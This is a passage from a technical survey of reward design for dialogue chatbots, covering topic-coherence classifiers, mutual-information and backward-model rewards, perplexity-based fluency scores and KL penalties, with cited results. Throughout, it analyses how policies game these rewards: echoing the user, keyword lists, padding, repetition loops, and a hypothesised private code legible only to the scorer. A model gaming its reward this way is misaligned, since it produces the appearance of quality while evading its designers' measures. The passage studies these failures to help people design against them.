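| News | None | 0.52 | 2.28 | 2.67 | 1.87 |
| | Coverage | 0.25 | 2.14 | 2.79 | 2.37 |
| | Coherence | 0.85 | 2.40 | 2.48 | 1.93 |
| | Both | 0.60 | 2.57 | 2.71 | 2.53 |
| Research abstracts | None | 0.57 | 1.58 | 2.55 | 1.40 |
| | Coverage | 0.27 | 1.73 | 2.77 | 1.96 |
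| | Coherence | 0.81 | 1.82 | 2.26 | 1.25 |
| | Both | 0.77 | 2.16 | 2.53 | 2.09 |

On the abstracts, training for coherence alone raised the classifier's score from 0.57 to 0.81 but lowered the overall human rating from 1.40 to 1.25. That drop is small for so few conversations, but other rows also show the classifier's score and human ratings moving in opposite directions. The bot trained on both rewards had a lower classifier score than the coherence-only bot on both types of passage, but people found it more coherent. Coverage training halved the classifier's score on the abstracts but slightly raised the human coherence rating. On a third set of passages, from Wikipedia, the coherence reward alone raised the overall human rating from 1.84 to 2.34, close to the 2.37 from training on both rewards.

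Cai and colleagues traced the problem to rewording. The coverage reward encouraged the bot to copy sentences from the passage, which kept them accurate and grammatical. The coherence reward encouraged it to write new sentences to suit the question, but the classifier did not check them against the passage. Asked what the Concorde airliner was famous for, the coherence-only bot answered that it was famous "for the speed of sound at Mach 2.04". This has the form of an answer but garbles the fact that Concorde could fly at over twice the speed of sound. Here the coverage reward did protect the true objective, because copying from the passage limited the errors that the coherence reward allowed.

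Other designers have made negatives by damaging real conversations. Khandelwal (2021), in *WeaSuL*, replaced one of the agent's replies with a random utterance or shuffled its word pairs. Shuffling should teach a classifier to give scrambled text a low score, which a cosine between averages can't do. Cui, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robust Online Dialogue Response Generation*, trained their classifier on human-labelled contradictions and gave it the whole conversation as input. It handles negation, which the cosine misses, but will probably accept dull replies because they contradict nothing. When a chatbot talked to itself, the classifier accepted only 22% of its utterances at the tenth turn. Choosing the best of 20 candidates by the classifier's own score raised this to 86%. The increase confirms that the selection worked, but isn't evidence that people would notice a difference.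 The classifier's scores correlated with human coherence ratings at 0.78, but people had rated only systems that were not optimised against it.

### A more recent scorer

Fan, Li and Zhu (2024), in *Improving Multi-party Dialogue Generation via Topic and Rhetorical Coherence*, worked on group chats about Ubuntu, where several conversations run at once and a reply has to fit the right one. They drew their negatives from the same chat, using utterances that answered somebody else. Their classifier was right 84% of the time. They then multiplied its probability $f$ by a keyword factor:

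$$R_{\text{topic}} = f \cdot e^{\,n/K - 1}$$

Here $K$ is the number of keywords in the reply, and $n$ is how many of them appear in a table of words that typically answer the message's keywords. The factor ranges from 0.37, when none of them appear, to 1, when all of them do. Because it depends on the proportion $n/K$, adding expected keywords doesn't raise the factor for a reply whose keywords are all expected, but it does for a reply that has an unexpected one. For example, adding an expected keyword to a reply with one expected and one unexpected keyword raises the factor from 0.61 to 0.72. Even a good change of subject scores low, because most of its keywords are unexpected.

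Two further rewards covered some of what the topic reward leaves out. The first, a rhetorical reward, compared how the reply related to the message, such as by answering a question or asking for clarification, with how the recorded human reply did. The second checked whether a model could identify the message from the reply. Removing the topic reward lowered the score for single-word overlap with the human replies the most, from 13.66 to 12.36. Removing the rhetorical reward lowered it by only 0.23, which Fan and colleagues attribute to poor automatic labelling of the relations. Three students rated 200 replies and found 73% relevant, compared with 63% for the best earlier system and 84% for people. Fluency was about the same for all three.

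All these results come from models that are small by present standards. Fan and colleagues also tried their method on the larger LLaMA, updating only part of the model, and found the results unsatisfactory. Current models rarely ignore the user's subject, so a topic reward is less useful than it was in 2018. The faults in the scorers remain, because they don't depend on which model is being trained. For evaluation, Fan and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge which of two replies was closer to the topic. A designer could also use such a judge as a reward, but it would take much more computation per reply than a cosine similarity.

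### Choices for the designer

A scorer that uses only the last turn adapts immediately when the user changes the subject. But a turn like "Really?" gives it no topic to compare the reply with, and it can't detect a reply that contradicts an earlier turn. Averaging over the whole history makes the scorer slow to adapt to a new subject. Suppose nine turns about football each have the vector (1, 0), and the user then asks about dinner, with the vector (0, 1). The average is (0.9, 0.1). A reply about dinner has a cosine of 0.11 with it, while another remark about football scores 0.99. Giving recent turns more weight reduces the problem, but adds a setting to tune. A classifier that takes the whole conversation as input can learn which turns matter, though it needs suitable training data and takes longer to run.

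Capping the score removes the incentive to make a related reply repetitive. In the coffee example, a cap of 0.4 would have given the Starbucks reply the maximum score, and the list of drinks could not have scored higher. However, the cap has to suit the scorer. The uncontrolled reply from See and colleagues scored about zero, while in the Weibo data even fluent replies unrelated to the message averaged 57 out of 100, so the same cap, 40 on that scale, would have given almost every reply the maximum score. An echo also reaches the cap, so another term has to penalise it.

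A penalty for words or word pairs copied from the user directly discourages echoing. It also discourages useful repetition, such as confirming a time or an address, and it misses paraphrases and lists of related words. See and colleagues found a similar side effect when they penalised word pairs the chatbot had already used. A version meant to ask a question on every turn did so only about 80% of the time, because pairs such as "do you" and "what is" occur in so many questions. With a trained classifier, the designer can instead add echoes and keyword lists to the negative examples. This takes little work, but it covers only exploits that somebody has already thought of, so the designer has to read the policy's highest-scoring replies during training and add new exploits to the negatives.

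## Scoring mutual information between message and reply

"I don't know" is grammatical and has no content words that could be off topic, so a fluency or topic score may not penalise it. Mutual information instead measures how much a reply reveals about the message it answers.

### From an average to a score for one reply

Mutual information is an average over all pairs of a message $q$ and a reply $a$, weighted by how often each pair occurs:

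$$I(Q;A) = \sum_{q,a} p(q,a)\,\log\frac{p(q,a)}{p(q)\,p(a)}$$

A chatbot that answers every message with "I don't know" has a mutual information of zero, because its replies don't depend on the messages. If a chatbot has a different reply for each of 1,000 equally common messages, the mutual information is log 1,000 (about 6.9 in natural logs), which is the maximum for that set of messages, even if the replies are gibberish.

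A reward has to score single replies, so designers use the quantity inside the average, called pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{pmi}(q,a) = \log p(a \mid q) - \log p(a)$$

The mutual information score is the log of the ratio of the reply's probability after this message to its overall probability. The table uses invented probabilities for the message "How old are you?", which makes up one message in a thousand in this example.

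| | "I don't know" | "Twenty-five" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given the message, $p(a \mid q)$ | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| Probability in general, $p(a)$ | 0.01 | 0.00002 |
| Pointwise mutual information | 0.7 | 5.3 |
| Probability of the message given the reply, $p(q \mid a)$ | 0.002 | 0.2 |

A model trained to imitate people would rank the dull reply, "I don't know", above "Twenty-five" because it is five times as likely. Pointwise mutual information ranks "Twenty-five" first because that reply is 200 times as likely after this question as it is in general, while "I don't know" is only twice as likely.

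### Two practical forms

In their 2015 paper, Li and colleagues added a weight $\lambda$ to control how strongly the score penalises generic replies:

$$\log p(a \mid q) - \lambda \log p(a)$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives ordinary likelihood, and setting it to 1 gives pointwise mutual information. In the example above, "Twenty-five" scores higher than "I don't know" when $\lambda$ is above about 0.26.

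The second form comes from Bayes' rule, which says that $\log p(a) = \log p(a \mid q) + \log p(q) - \log p(q \mid a)$. Substituting this into the first form gives

$$(1-\lambda)\log p(a \mid q) + \lambda \log p(q \mid a) - \lambda \log p(q)$$

The last term is the same for every reply to a given message, so it doesn't affect their ranking, and designers drop it. This leaves a mixture of a forward score and a backward score. The backward score comes from a backward model with the same architecture as the forward model.

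The two forms are mathematically equal, but only the first can guide the choice of each word during generation. The second needs a complete reply before the backward model can score it, so Li and colleagues generated a long list of candidates with the forward model and then reranked them. They used both forms only to choose replies from models trained in the usual way, so they could adjust $\lambda$ without retraining.

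On film subtitles, four stock sentences made up 32% of the plain model's replies. The proportion of distinct word pairs rose from 0.014 with the plain model to 0.066 with the subtracted form and 0.030 with the mixed form. On Twitter conversations the mixed form scored higher than the subtracted form, at 0.270 against 0.175, and the plain model scored 0.107. The researchers suggested that the candidate replies for subtitles were so uniformly dull that reranking could not help much. Crowdworkers preferred the mixed form to the plain model on Twitter by a small but statistically significant margin, though they had been instructed to favour specific replies over generic ones.

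Reranking made dull replies less common but did not eliminate them. In a sample from Li's lecture slides *Neural Dialogue Generation*, the mutual-information model's reply to "what is your full name?" was "i have no idea".

### What the usual reward adds up to

In their 2016 reward, Li and colleagues simply added the forward and backward scores. By Bayes' rule, the backward part is the pointwise mutual information plus a constant, so

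$$\log p(a \mid q) + \log p(q \mid a) = \log p(a \mid q) + \text{pmi}(q,a) + \log p(q)$$

The common "mutual information" reward is therefore partly a likelihood reward. It rewards a reply both for being specific to the message and for being likely under the supervised model. In the example, "Twenty-five" leads by 4.6 on pointwise mutual information but by only 3.0 on the sum. The likelihood part is useful because it discourages replies that no person would write. A designer who wants to reward only pointwise mutual information can use the backward score alone.

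The identity assumes that all the probabilities are unscaled and come from one consistent distribution, and the 2016 reward breaks both conditions. Its per-word averaging does little harm in the backward part, where it only changes that part's weight because the message length is the same for every reply. In the forward part, averaging can reverse a ranking because it favours several predictable words over a single surprising one. In the example, the message has four words, "I don't know" has three and "Twenty-five" has one. With these lengths, the scaled totals are −2.9 for the dull reply and −5.9 for the specific one.

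Separately trained models don't obey Bayes' rule exactly, because each makes its own errors. In the 2016 reward, the forward model was also conditioned on the two previous turns, while the backward model predicted only the last. Sharma and colleagues weighted the two halves equally in their empathy system and took the forward probability from the policy itself. This creates a feedback loop in which replies the policy already gives high probability earn more reward and become more probable.

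### How replies exploit the score

Subtracting $\log p(a)$ penalises fluent wording along with generic wording. Suppose a garbled reply has a log-probability of −40 given the message and −46 in general. The difference is 6, which beats the 5.3 of "Twenty-five", although neither model was trained on enough garbled text for its estimate to be reliable. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the garbled reply scores −17 and "Twenty-five" about −0.1. Li and colleagues expected a weight below 1 to prevent the problem, but found that the method still tended to select ungrammatical replies. They therefore subtracted the general log-probability only for the first few words, which largely determine the rest of the reply, because the ungrammatical stretches tended to come later. In a combined reward, the subtraction also counteracts any fluency term that adds $\log p(a)$ back.

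A model trained to maximise the backward score can exploit it by copying the message. *DialoGPT* (2019), which introduced a chatbot pre-trained on Reddit conversations, used reinforcement learning to maximise the backward probability alone. The reward on validation data improved steadily, but the model ended up simply repeating what the user had written. The paper calls this a poor local optimum and suspects the expressive power of the transformer architecture, since earlier work with recurrent networks had not collapsed in this way. But copying is close to the best possible solution for this reward, because it gives every message its own reply, so a better optimiser would probably have found it sooner. *DialoGPT* went back to sampling candidates from the ordinary model and used the backward probability only to rank them.

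A backward model is trained on human conversations, where few replies copy the message. It has presumably learned that messages and replies share words, and it extends that pattern to replies that repeat every word of the message, which is another case of extremal Goodhart.

A policy could also learn wording that only the backward model can decode. If the two train together, they can develop any consistent code, such as ending every reply to a question about age with the word "teapot". The policy has less freedom if the backward model stays fixed, because it has to find odd phrases that already lead that model to predict the right message. This exploit follows from the formula and is not an observed result.

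The opposite error is to undervalue good replies that reveal little about the message. "Yes" is often the right answer, but thousands of messages could have prompted it. The formula also implies that a policy optimised for this term should learn to restate the question in its answer ("Yes, I do like coffee"), which is harmless once but tiresome over a whole conversation.

### Training on a lower bound

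Reranking can only choose among replies that an ordinary model already generates. In *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization*, Zhang, Galley and colleagues (2018) wanted to train the model itself to write informative replies. They also objected to $\lambda$, because any hand-picked value other than 1 departs from true mutual information.

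Their starting point is that mutual information equals $H(Q) - H(Q \mid A)$, the uncertainty about the message before seeing the reply minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Working out the remaining uncertainty requires the true probability of each message given each reply, which nobody knows. A backward model can stand in for it, because an imperfect model can only make the remaining uncertainty look larger on average:

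$$I(Q;A) \;\ge\; H(Q) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log p_{\text{back}}(q \mid a)\right]$$

The expectation is over users' messages and the policy's replies. The two sides differ by the average KL divergence, which measures how far the backward model's probabilities are from the true ones. $H(Q)$ depends only on what users write, so raising the bound means raising the backward log-probability. Zhang and colleagues did this with policy gradients.

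The bound implies that a policy can't earn a high average backward reward unless its replies carry information about the messages. A policy that repeats each message gives replies that contain all of that information, so the fault is in choosing mutual information as a proxy, and a more accurate backward model would not fix it.

Zhang and colleagues gave this term a weight of 0.1 and combined it with adversarial training, in which a second network learns to tell generated replies from human ones and the policy learns to make that harder. They called the method adversarial information maximisation. A dual version also trains the backward model adversarially, so that its guesses resemble real messages. They trained on 2 million message-reply pairs from Reddit and 7 million from Twitter.

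| System | BLEU, Reddit | Distinct word pairs, Reddit | BLEU, Twitter | Distinct word pairs, Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 1.85 | 0.153 | 0.64 | 0.084 |
| Reranking by mutual information | 1.87 | 0.127 | 0.80 | 0.105 |
| Adversarial training only | 1.83 | 0.199 | 0.62 | 0.102 |
| Adversarial plus information term | 2.04 | 0.205 | 0.85 | 0.092 |
| Dual version | 1.93 | 0.220 | 0.81 | 0.137 |

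Comparing the third and fourth rows isolates the effect of the information term. Adding it raised BLEU on both data sets. The variety of word pairs barely changed on Reddit and fell on Twitter, although a measure of how evenly the model used longer phrases improved. So most of the extra variety on Reddit came from adversarial training, and the information term mainly tied replies more closely to their messages.

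Human judges saw much smaller differences. For each of 600 Reddit messages, seven crowdworkers compared each pair of replies. The dual version beat reranking by 51.6% to 48.4% on informativeness and was about level on relevance, at 49.7% to 50.3%. It beat the supervised model by 53.2% to 46.8% on informativeness. Human replies beat the dual version by 61.5% to 38.5%. Training the dual version took about 3.5 times as much computation as training the supervised model, for a gain over reranking that few users would notice. A specific reply can still be a bad one. For example, the system with the information term answered "Why would he throw a lighter at you?" with "Though he didn't use a potato."

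### When the backward model is bland

Zhang and colleagues built the dual version because a backward model's output can be as bland as a forward model's. If the backward model predicts much the same message for every reply, all replies get similar scores and the reward no longer separates specific replies from generic ones.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2020) argued in *Adversarial Mutual Information for Text Generation* that joint training makes this worse. A backward model that learns from the policy's output is trained to recover specific messages from uninformative replies, so it ends up rewarding those replies. They tested this by having backward models recover messages from generated and human replies, then measuring how similar each recovered message was to the real one. A fixed backward model scored 0.809 on generated replies and 0.812 on human ones. After joint training the scores were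 0.807 and 0.805, so the model now recovered messages slightly better from generated replies than from human ones. This is the predicted direction, but a difference of a few thousandths is weak evidence.

Their remedy was to train the backward model to succeed on human replies and fail on generated ones, which widened the gap between the two scores, to 0.820 and 0.776. The policy can then earn reward only by making its replies informative in the way human replies are, which should also discourage private codes. Five judges compared outputs for 120 conversations from PersonaChat. With a recurrent network, they preferred the new method in 62% of comparisons and ordinary joint training in 24%. With a transformer, the figures were 54% and 28%. The method also added random noise to vary the policy's samples, so the backward model may not account for all of the improvement. In one example, the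 user asks what the speaker's degree is in, and the ordinary policy answers but then asks an unrelated question: "I am studying law. What is your favorite color?"

Joint training is not always harmful, since it earned the best human ratings in the coherence experiments by Zhang, Lan and colleagues. Designers can repeat the measurement by Pan and colleagues during training with little extra compute. If the backward model predicts the original message better from generated replies than from human ones, that is a reason to stop.

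### Dual-learning rewards for emotional dialogue

Dual learning trains two models on opposite tasks and uses each to score the other. *CDL* (Shen and Feng, 2020) applies it to a chatbot that has to reply with a chosen emotion. This requirement makes dull replies more of a problem, because fewer replies qualify and the model settles on a stock phrase for each emotion. When asked for disgust, such a system might answer "You are so bad" to any message.

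Shen and Feng gave the forward model a content reward and an emotion reward. The content reward was the backward model's probability of recovering the message. The emotion reward was a classifier's probability for the chosen emotion, plus half the proportion of words in the reply that came from a list for that emotion. The two models took turns learning while the other stayed fixed. After every reward update, the learning model also took an imitation step on a real message and reply, because they warned that training on the rewards alone could easily collapse into unreadable text that scores well.

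Three annotators rated replies to 200 messages. Content scores averaged 1.286 out of 2, compared with 1.256 for the Emotional Chatting Machine, the earlier system on which both models were built. Emotion scores averaged 0.582 out of 1, compared with 0.483, so most of the gain was in emotion. In automatic tests, combining the two rewards produced more varied replies than using either alone. The proportion of distinct word pairs was 0.177 for the earlier system, 0.182 with the content reward alone, 0.193 with the emotion reward alone and 0.221 with both.

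The content reward, as printed, is the probability of the message, not its logarithm. If each word in a ten-word message has a probability of 0.1, the message has a probability of one in ten billion, which is negligible next to an emotion reward close to 1. The jump from 0.193 to 0.221 suggests that the actual program rescaled the content reward, but a designer who copied the printed formula would get almost no content reward.

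### Uses with larger language models

Recent work applies the same quantity to other pairs of texts. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) scores a step in a chain of reasoning by how much it raises the probability of the target answer. *BOW* (2025) trains a model to write reasoning and rewards it according to how well a separate scorer predicts the next word from that reasoning alone. The paper shows that a log-probability version of this reward maximises mutual information between the reasoning and the word if the scorer is roughly calibrated. Optimisation tends to make the scorer less well calibrated, because it pushes the policy towards text unlike the scorer's training data.

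*Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (2025) rewards a turn for improving a model's prediction of the user's type. Because the reward measures information about the user rather than the last message, echoing that message is rewarded only if it helps identify the user. *PromptNCE* (2026) has language models estimate pointwise mutual information from prompts alone, but uses the estimates for evaluation, not training.

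*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest descendant of the backward reward. A small language model infers the instruction from a reply, and the reward is the word overlap between the inferred instruction and the real one. This can catch some factual errors. If a reply names pandas as the animal that symbolises the United States, the model may infer that the question was about China.

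The researchers tested 13 small models on choosing the best of four replies, where chance is 25%. Backward inference averaged 59.6% on a set that tests whether replies stay on the subject, but 27.9% on factual accuracy, 27.2% on mathematics and 23.3% on precise instructions, so it mainly detects off-topic replies. The researchers report an average improvement of 79.6% over asking the same models to judge replies directly, but those judges mostly scored below chance. With GPT-4.1 as the scorer, the advantage on the first set was smaller, with backward inference scoring 75.0% and direct judging 73.4%. The researchers left out a set with one-word answers, which give the model too little information, and another where the right response was to refuse.

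Wang and colleagues also used the score as a training reward for a 7-billion-parameter model, on 12,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations. The model's average over five benchmarks rose from 62.3 to 64.6 when a 1.7-billion-parameter model did the guessing, and to 63.5 when the same small model acted as a judge instead. Those benchmarks cover reasoning, science, mathematics and following instructions, so they don't show whether the model became better to talk to.

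The policy's benchmark scores went up, so it evidently did not end up just repeating the instruction. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that copying the instruction can fool their method. They tested this by inserting a paraphrase of the instruction into bad replies. Accuracy fell but stayed above that of the judges under comparable attacks. They argue that verbatim copying is rare and easy to detect with simple rules, but a paraphrase is harder to detect. Their test also used ready-made paraphrases, whereas a policy in training can keep adjusting its wording for as long as the reward rises.

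## Scoring fluency with a language model

A list of on-topic words can get a high topic score, and a garbled reply can score well under a backward model. To penalise bad grammar, designers add a term based on the probability that a language model assigns to the reply's words. This works against garbled text, which is improbable under any good language model. But the most probable replies are not the best ones, so the term is unreliable at high probabilities.

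### Turning probability into a reward

A fluency score starts from the average negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is the per-word log-probability with its sign reversed. For a reply $a$ of $N$ words,

$$\text{NLL}(a) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(a_i \mid a_1,\dots,a_{i-1})$$

Perplexity is $e^{\text{NLL}}$. Suppose a model gives the words of "I love my old dog" the probabilities 0.2, 0.1, 0.25, 0.02 and 0.1. Their product is 0.00001, whose natural log is −11.5, so the NLL averaged over the five words is 2.3 and the perplexity is 10. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to a choice among ten equally likely words at each step.

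A reward has to be higher for better replies, so designers have to turn these numbers round. Liu and colleagues used the average log-probability itself, and Sharma and colleagues used inverse perplexity, which is 0.1 for the example. Mesgar, Simpson and Gurevych (2020), in *Improving Factual Consistency Between a Response and Persona Facts*, used a clipped linear score that runs from 0 to 1:

$$R = \frac{\alpha - \min(\text{NLL},\,\alpha)}{\alpha}$$

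They set $\alpha$ to 4, the highest NLL their scoring model gave to a supervised chatbot's replies. The example then scores 0.42, and any reply with a perplexity above about 55 scores 0.

| Perplexity | Average log-probability | Inverse perplexity | Clipped linear score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4.61 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 50 | −3.91 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10 | −2.30 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| 5 | −1.61 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
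| 1.5 | −0.41 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

Inverse perplexity gives garbled and awkward replies nearly the same score, and it rises most when an already predictable reply becomes more predictable. The average log-probability has no lower limit, so a few garbled samples can dominate a training batch. Clipping low scores prevents this but leaves the top of the scale unchanged. All three scores reach their maximum when every word has a probability of 1, which would make the reply far more predictable than anything people write.

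### Why the likeliest text is bad text

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, measured what happens near that maximum. They had GPT-2, a general language model trained on web pages, continue the openings of real web documents for up to 200 tokens, producing 5,000 passages with each decoding method. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely next word. Beam search keeps several partial texts and looks for the most likely whole text. Nucleus sampling picks the next word at random from the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, here 95%. The last column gives the share of passages that ended in a phrase repeated at least three times.

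| Source of the text | Perplexity under GPT-2 | Ended in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Unrestricted sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.13 | 0.36% |

GPT-2 with beam search repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over when prompted to continue a news story about English-speaking unicorns. An inverse-perplexity reward would be 0.67 for the text produced by greedy decoding and 0.08 for the human text.

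Repetitive text scores well because each repetition of a phrase makes the next one more probable. Holtzman and colleagues found this for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including random ones. Very short texts also score well. With a wide enough beam search, GPT-2 produced no text at all. The researchers conjecture that human text is less predictable because people avoid stating the obvious, in which case even a better language model would score human text below more predictable text.

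Text can also be too improbable, as the unrestricted sampling shows, so quality should peak somewhere in between. To find this peak, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) had 146 crowdworkers rate 100 GPT-2 continuations on a five-point scale in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*. Ratings rose with log-probability up to −58.09 and then fell. For a 30-token continuation, the length in the paper's main experiment, this is a perplexity of about 7. For an opening about the Atlanta Falcons football team, a reasonable continuation had a log-probability of −74, while one that soon began copying the opening had −14. The exact turning point is uncertain because each plotted average covers only five sentences.

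Fewer than 0.5% of ordinary samples fell beyond the turning point, so checking ordinary samples would miss the decline, as in other cases of extremal Goodhart. An upper cut-off on likelihood may not be enough. Zhang and colleagues built a decoder that favoured likely sentences but rejected any beyond the turning point, and it still did worse than ordinary word-by-word sampling methods.

Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, proposed an explanation for where the peak lies. A text's negative log-probability measures how much information it carries, and they argued that good text carries about as much as the average text sampled from the model, which is the model's entropy. Five people rated each of more than 3,000 stories and summaries. The human texts and the best-rated machine texts clustered around the entropy, while the worst-rated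 ones tended to carry much less information. Texts within one standard deviation of the entropy had significantly higher ratings than those outside it.

This suggests rewarding a reply for having an NLL close to that typical of human replies, rather than the lowest possible NLL. That would remove the incentive to loop, but because the NLL is an average, a reply that is half cliché and half gibberish can also score well.

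### Newer models

These experiments used GPT-2 or models of similar age. Today's chatbots have had further training on instructions and human preferences, and the relationship between likelihood and quality looks different in them when single replies are compared. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, sampled replies from a preference-trained, 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 under 25 decoding settings. They compared each reply's probability under the original model with its score from a reward model. Likelier single replies tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.38. But settings that produced likelier replies on average produced lower-scoring ones. Across large sets of replies, the correlation between average log-probability and average reward was −0.93. The reward model's score is itself a proxy for quality.

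*Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) reports a compatible result on reasoning and common-sense questions, with a language model judging whether each answer was correct. Probability helped to identify good answers up to an average log-probability of about −2.5, after which the benefit levelled off. The paper recommends using probability as a minimum standard rather than maximising it. Correctness differs from fluency, but the advice suits a fluency reward, which is mainly there to keep out broken sentences.

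Newer models can still get stuck in loops. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* tested open reasoning models on competition mathematics at different decoding temperatures. A low temperature exaggerates the differences between word probabilities, and a temperature of zero amounts to greedy decoding. All the reasoning models looped at low temperature, but larger ones looped less. Within one family, 76% of responses looped for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, compared with 37% for one with 32 billion. Several instruction-tuned models looped little.

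The paper's explanation resembles the one for "I don't know". Suppose the training text restates a known fact 30% of the time and otherwise takes a useful next step. If the model can't tell which of five steps is the useful one, it gives each one a 14% probability, and restating the fact becomes the most likely choice. Raising the temperature reduces loops but doesn't correct the model's probabilities, so a reward based on them would still favour the loop. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) describes the same problem in deployed systems, where greedy decoding can continue a loop until it reaches the length limit.

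### Choices and the exploits they invite

A designer first has to decide whether to divide a reply's log-probability by its length. The total falls with every added word, so it favours short replies. "I love my old dog" scores −11.5 in total, while "OK", with a probability of 0.05, scores −3.

Dividing by length rewards padding instead. Suppose the policy adds "at the end of the day" to the reply about the dog. If "at" has a probability of 0.02 and the next five words 0.9 each, the perplexity drops from 10 to 4.3, and inverse perplexity more than doubles. Nonsense padding can also lower perplexity. *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* (2022) describes a short Chinese sentence whose perplexity fell from 17.21 to 5.85 after the researchers put a long string of nonsense words in front of it.

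Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, repeated the last ten tokens of each of 2,786 texts from good Wikipedia articles twelve times, which cut the average perplexity from 412 to 4.84. A few very high values inflated the first average, but perplexity fell for every text. Scores for short texts were erratic. Texts under 25 tokens, the length of many chat replies, mostly scored between 100 and 1,000. In a related test, removing only the final punctuation mark raised the average perplexity from 169 to 280. A strict length limit, such as the 20-token cap Mesgar and colleagues put on replies, reduces the room for padding.

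The scoring model also needs to suit the kind of text it scores. On held-out lines from PersonaChat, Mesgar and colleagues measured a perplexity of 108.29 with an untuned GPT model and 10.01 after fine-tuning it on other lines from the same collection. With their clipped score, a human line of average perplexity would score 0 with the untuned model and 0.42 with the tuned one. Using a general model as the scorer therefore pushes a chatbot towards the style of that model's training text, such as web articles. Fine-tuning removes this bias, but the scorer then favours stock lines from the dialogue collection, which the policy can repeat for reward.

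Designers must also choose whether to give the scorer the conversation. Liu and colleagues scored the reply alone, which favours generally common sentences, including dull replies. With the conversation included, the scorer can give a high score to a fragment such as "Twenty-five" when it is a natural answer, but copying also raises the score, as in the Falcons example. In-context scoring also duplicates the forward half of the usual mutual information reward, so a designer who uses both gives likelihood more weight than the listed weights suggest.

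Neither version compares replies to different messages. One system that Sharma and colleagues tested had almost no variety, with distinct word pairs making up 0.02% of its output. Yet its perplexity of 8.71 was about the same as that of DialoGPT, which was far more varied.

Since likelihood favours loops, many designers add a separate repetition penalty. Mesgar and colleagues subtracted from 1 the proportion of words that immediately repeat the word before. This catches "hunting hunting hunting", which their chatbot produced when they trained it only to state facts from its profile. The same training also produced a reply consisting of "i also fix airplanes" twice and then "i also fix them" twice. That reply would score a perfect 1 because no word occurs twice in a row.

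Counting repeated phrases catches that loop, but the designer must choose a phrase length and a threshold. The study of reasoning models counted a response as looping if a sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times, so it could never flag a 20-token chat reply. Phrase counts also miss loops that change the wording, and a penalty within one reply misses loops across turns. Checking overall word variety is not a substitute for counting phrases. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026) found a case in which two likelihood scorers agreed with each other and token entropy, a measure of how evenly a text uses its vocabulary, failed to reveal repetitive output. Adding a second language model as a scorer may not help, since both models can share a preference for repetition.

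A designer with enough computing power can ask a large language model to grade fluency directly. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) compared such a judge with human raters and found sufficient agreement on fluency, though less on whether a text followed its instruction. A judge can give a low score to repetitive text that perplexity would reward. The comparison used text that had not been optimised against the judge, so it gives little evidence of how well the judge would work as a training target.

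### Rewarding likelihood or matching a distribution

Whichever language model does the scoring, a policy rewarded for likelihood scores highest by always giving the single most probable reply. The reward therefore removes variety even if every reply it favours is good. Mesgar and colleagues' chatbot hardly ever mentioned its profile when it was trained on their fluency score alone.

A KL penalty also uses a language model's probabilities, but it has a different optimum. It charges the policy $\pi$ for moving away from a reference model $p$, usually the supervised model that training started from:

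$$-\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log p(a)] + H(\pi)$$

The first part is the likelihood reward. The second is the policy's entropy, which is higher when the policy spreads its probability over more replies. Their sum is highest when the policy matches the reference exactly. Zhang and colleagues similarly framed text generation as maximising human-rated quality plus weighted entropy, and argued that open-ended dialogue needs a large weight on entropy.

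With a task reward $r$ and a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy is the reference reweighted by the reward, as Tan and colleagues set out:

$$\pi(a) \propto p(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference gives replies A, B and C the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the task reward is 1 for C and 0 for the others. With all weights set to 1, the best policies are:

| Training objective | A | B | C |
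|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood reward alone | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| KL penalty alone | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Task and likelihood rewards | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Task reward and KL penalty | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Task and likelihood rewards and KL penalty | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

With the KL penalty, C becomes twice as common and the model still produces the other replies. Cui and colleagues rewarded coherence and used a KL penalty, with no likelihood term, to keep the replies fluent. The penalty preserves the reference model's faults as well as its variety, so starting from a supervised model that gives dull replies is still a problem.

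The last row shows the result of using both when the reference model also scores fluency. The likelihood reward squares the reference probabilities before the task reward applies, which moves the policy back towards A. In general, the exponent is $1 + w/\beta$ for a likelihood weight of $w$. This has much the same effect as lowering the temperature, which made the reasoning models loop.

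## Combining the terms into one number

The weighted sum $R = w_1r_1 + \dots + w_Kr_K$ combines the reward terms into one number, where $r_i$ is the score on term $i$ and $w_i$ is that term's weight. A term's effect on training depends on both its weight and how much its scores vary. Some pairs of terms partly cancel each other out.

### Effective weights

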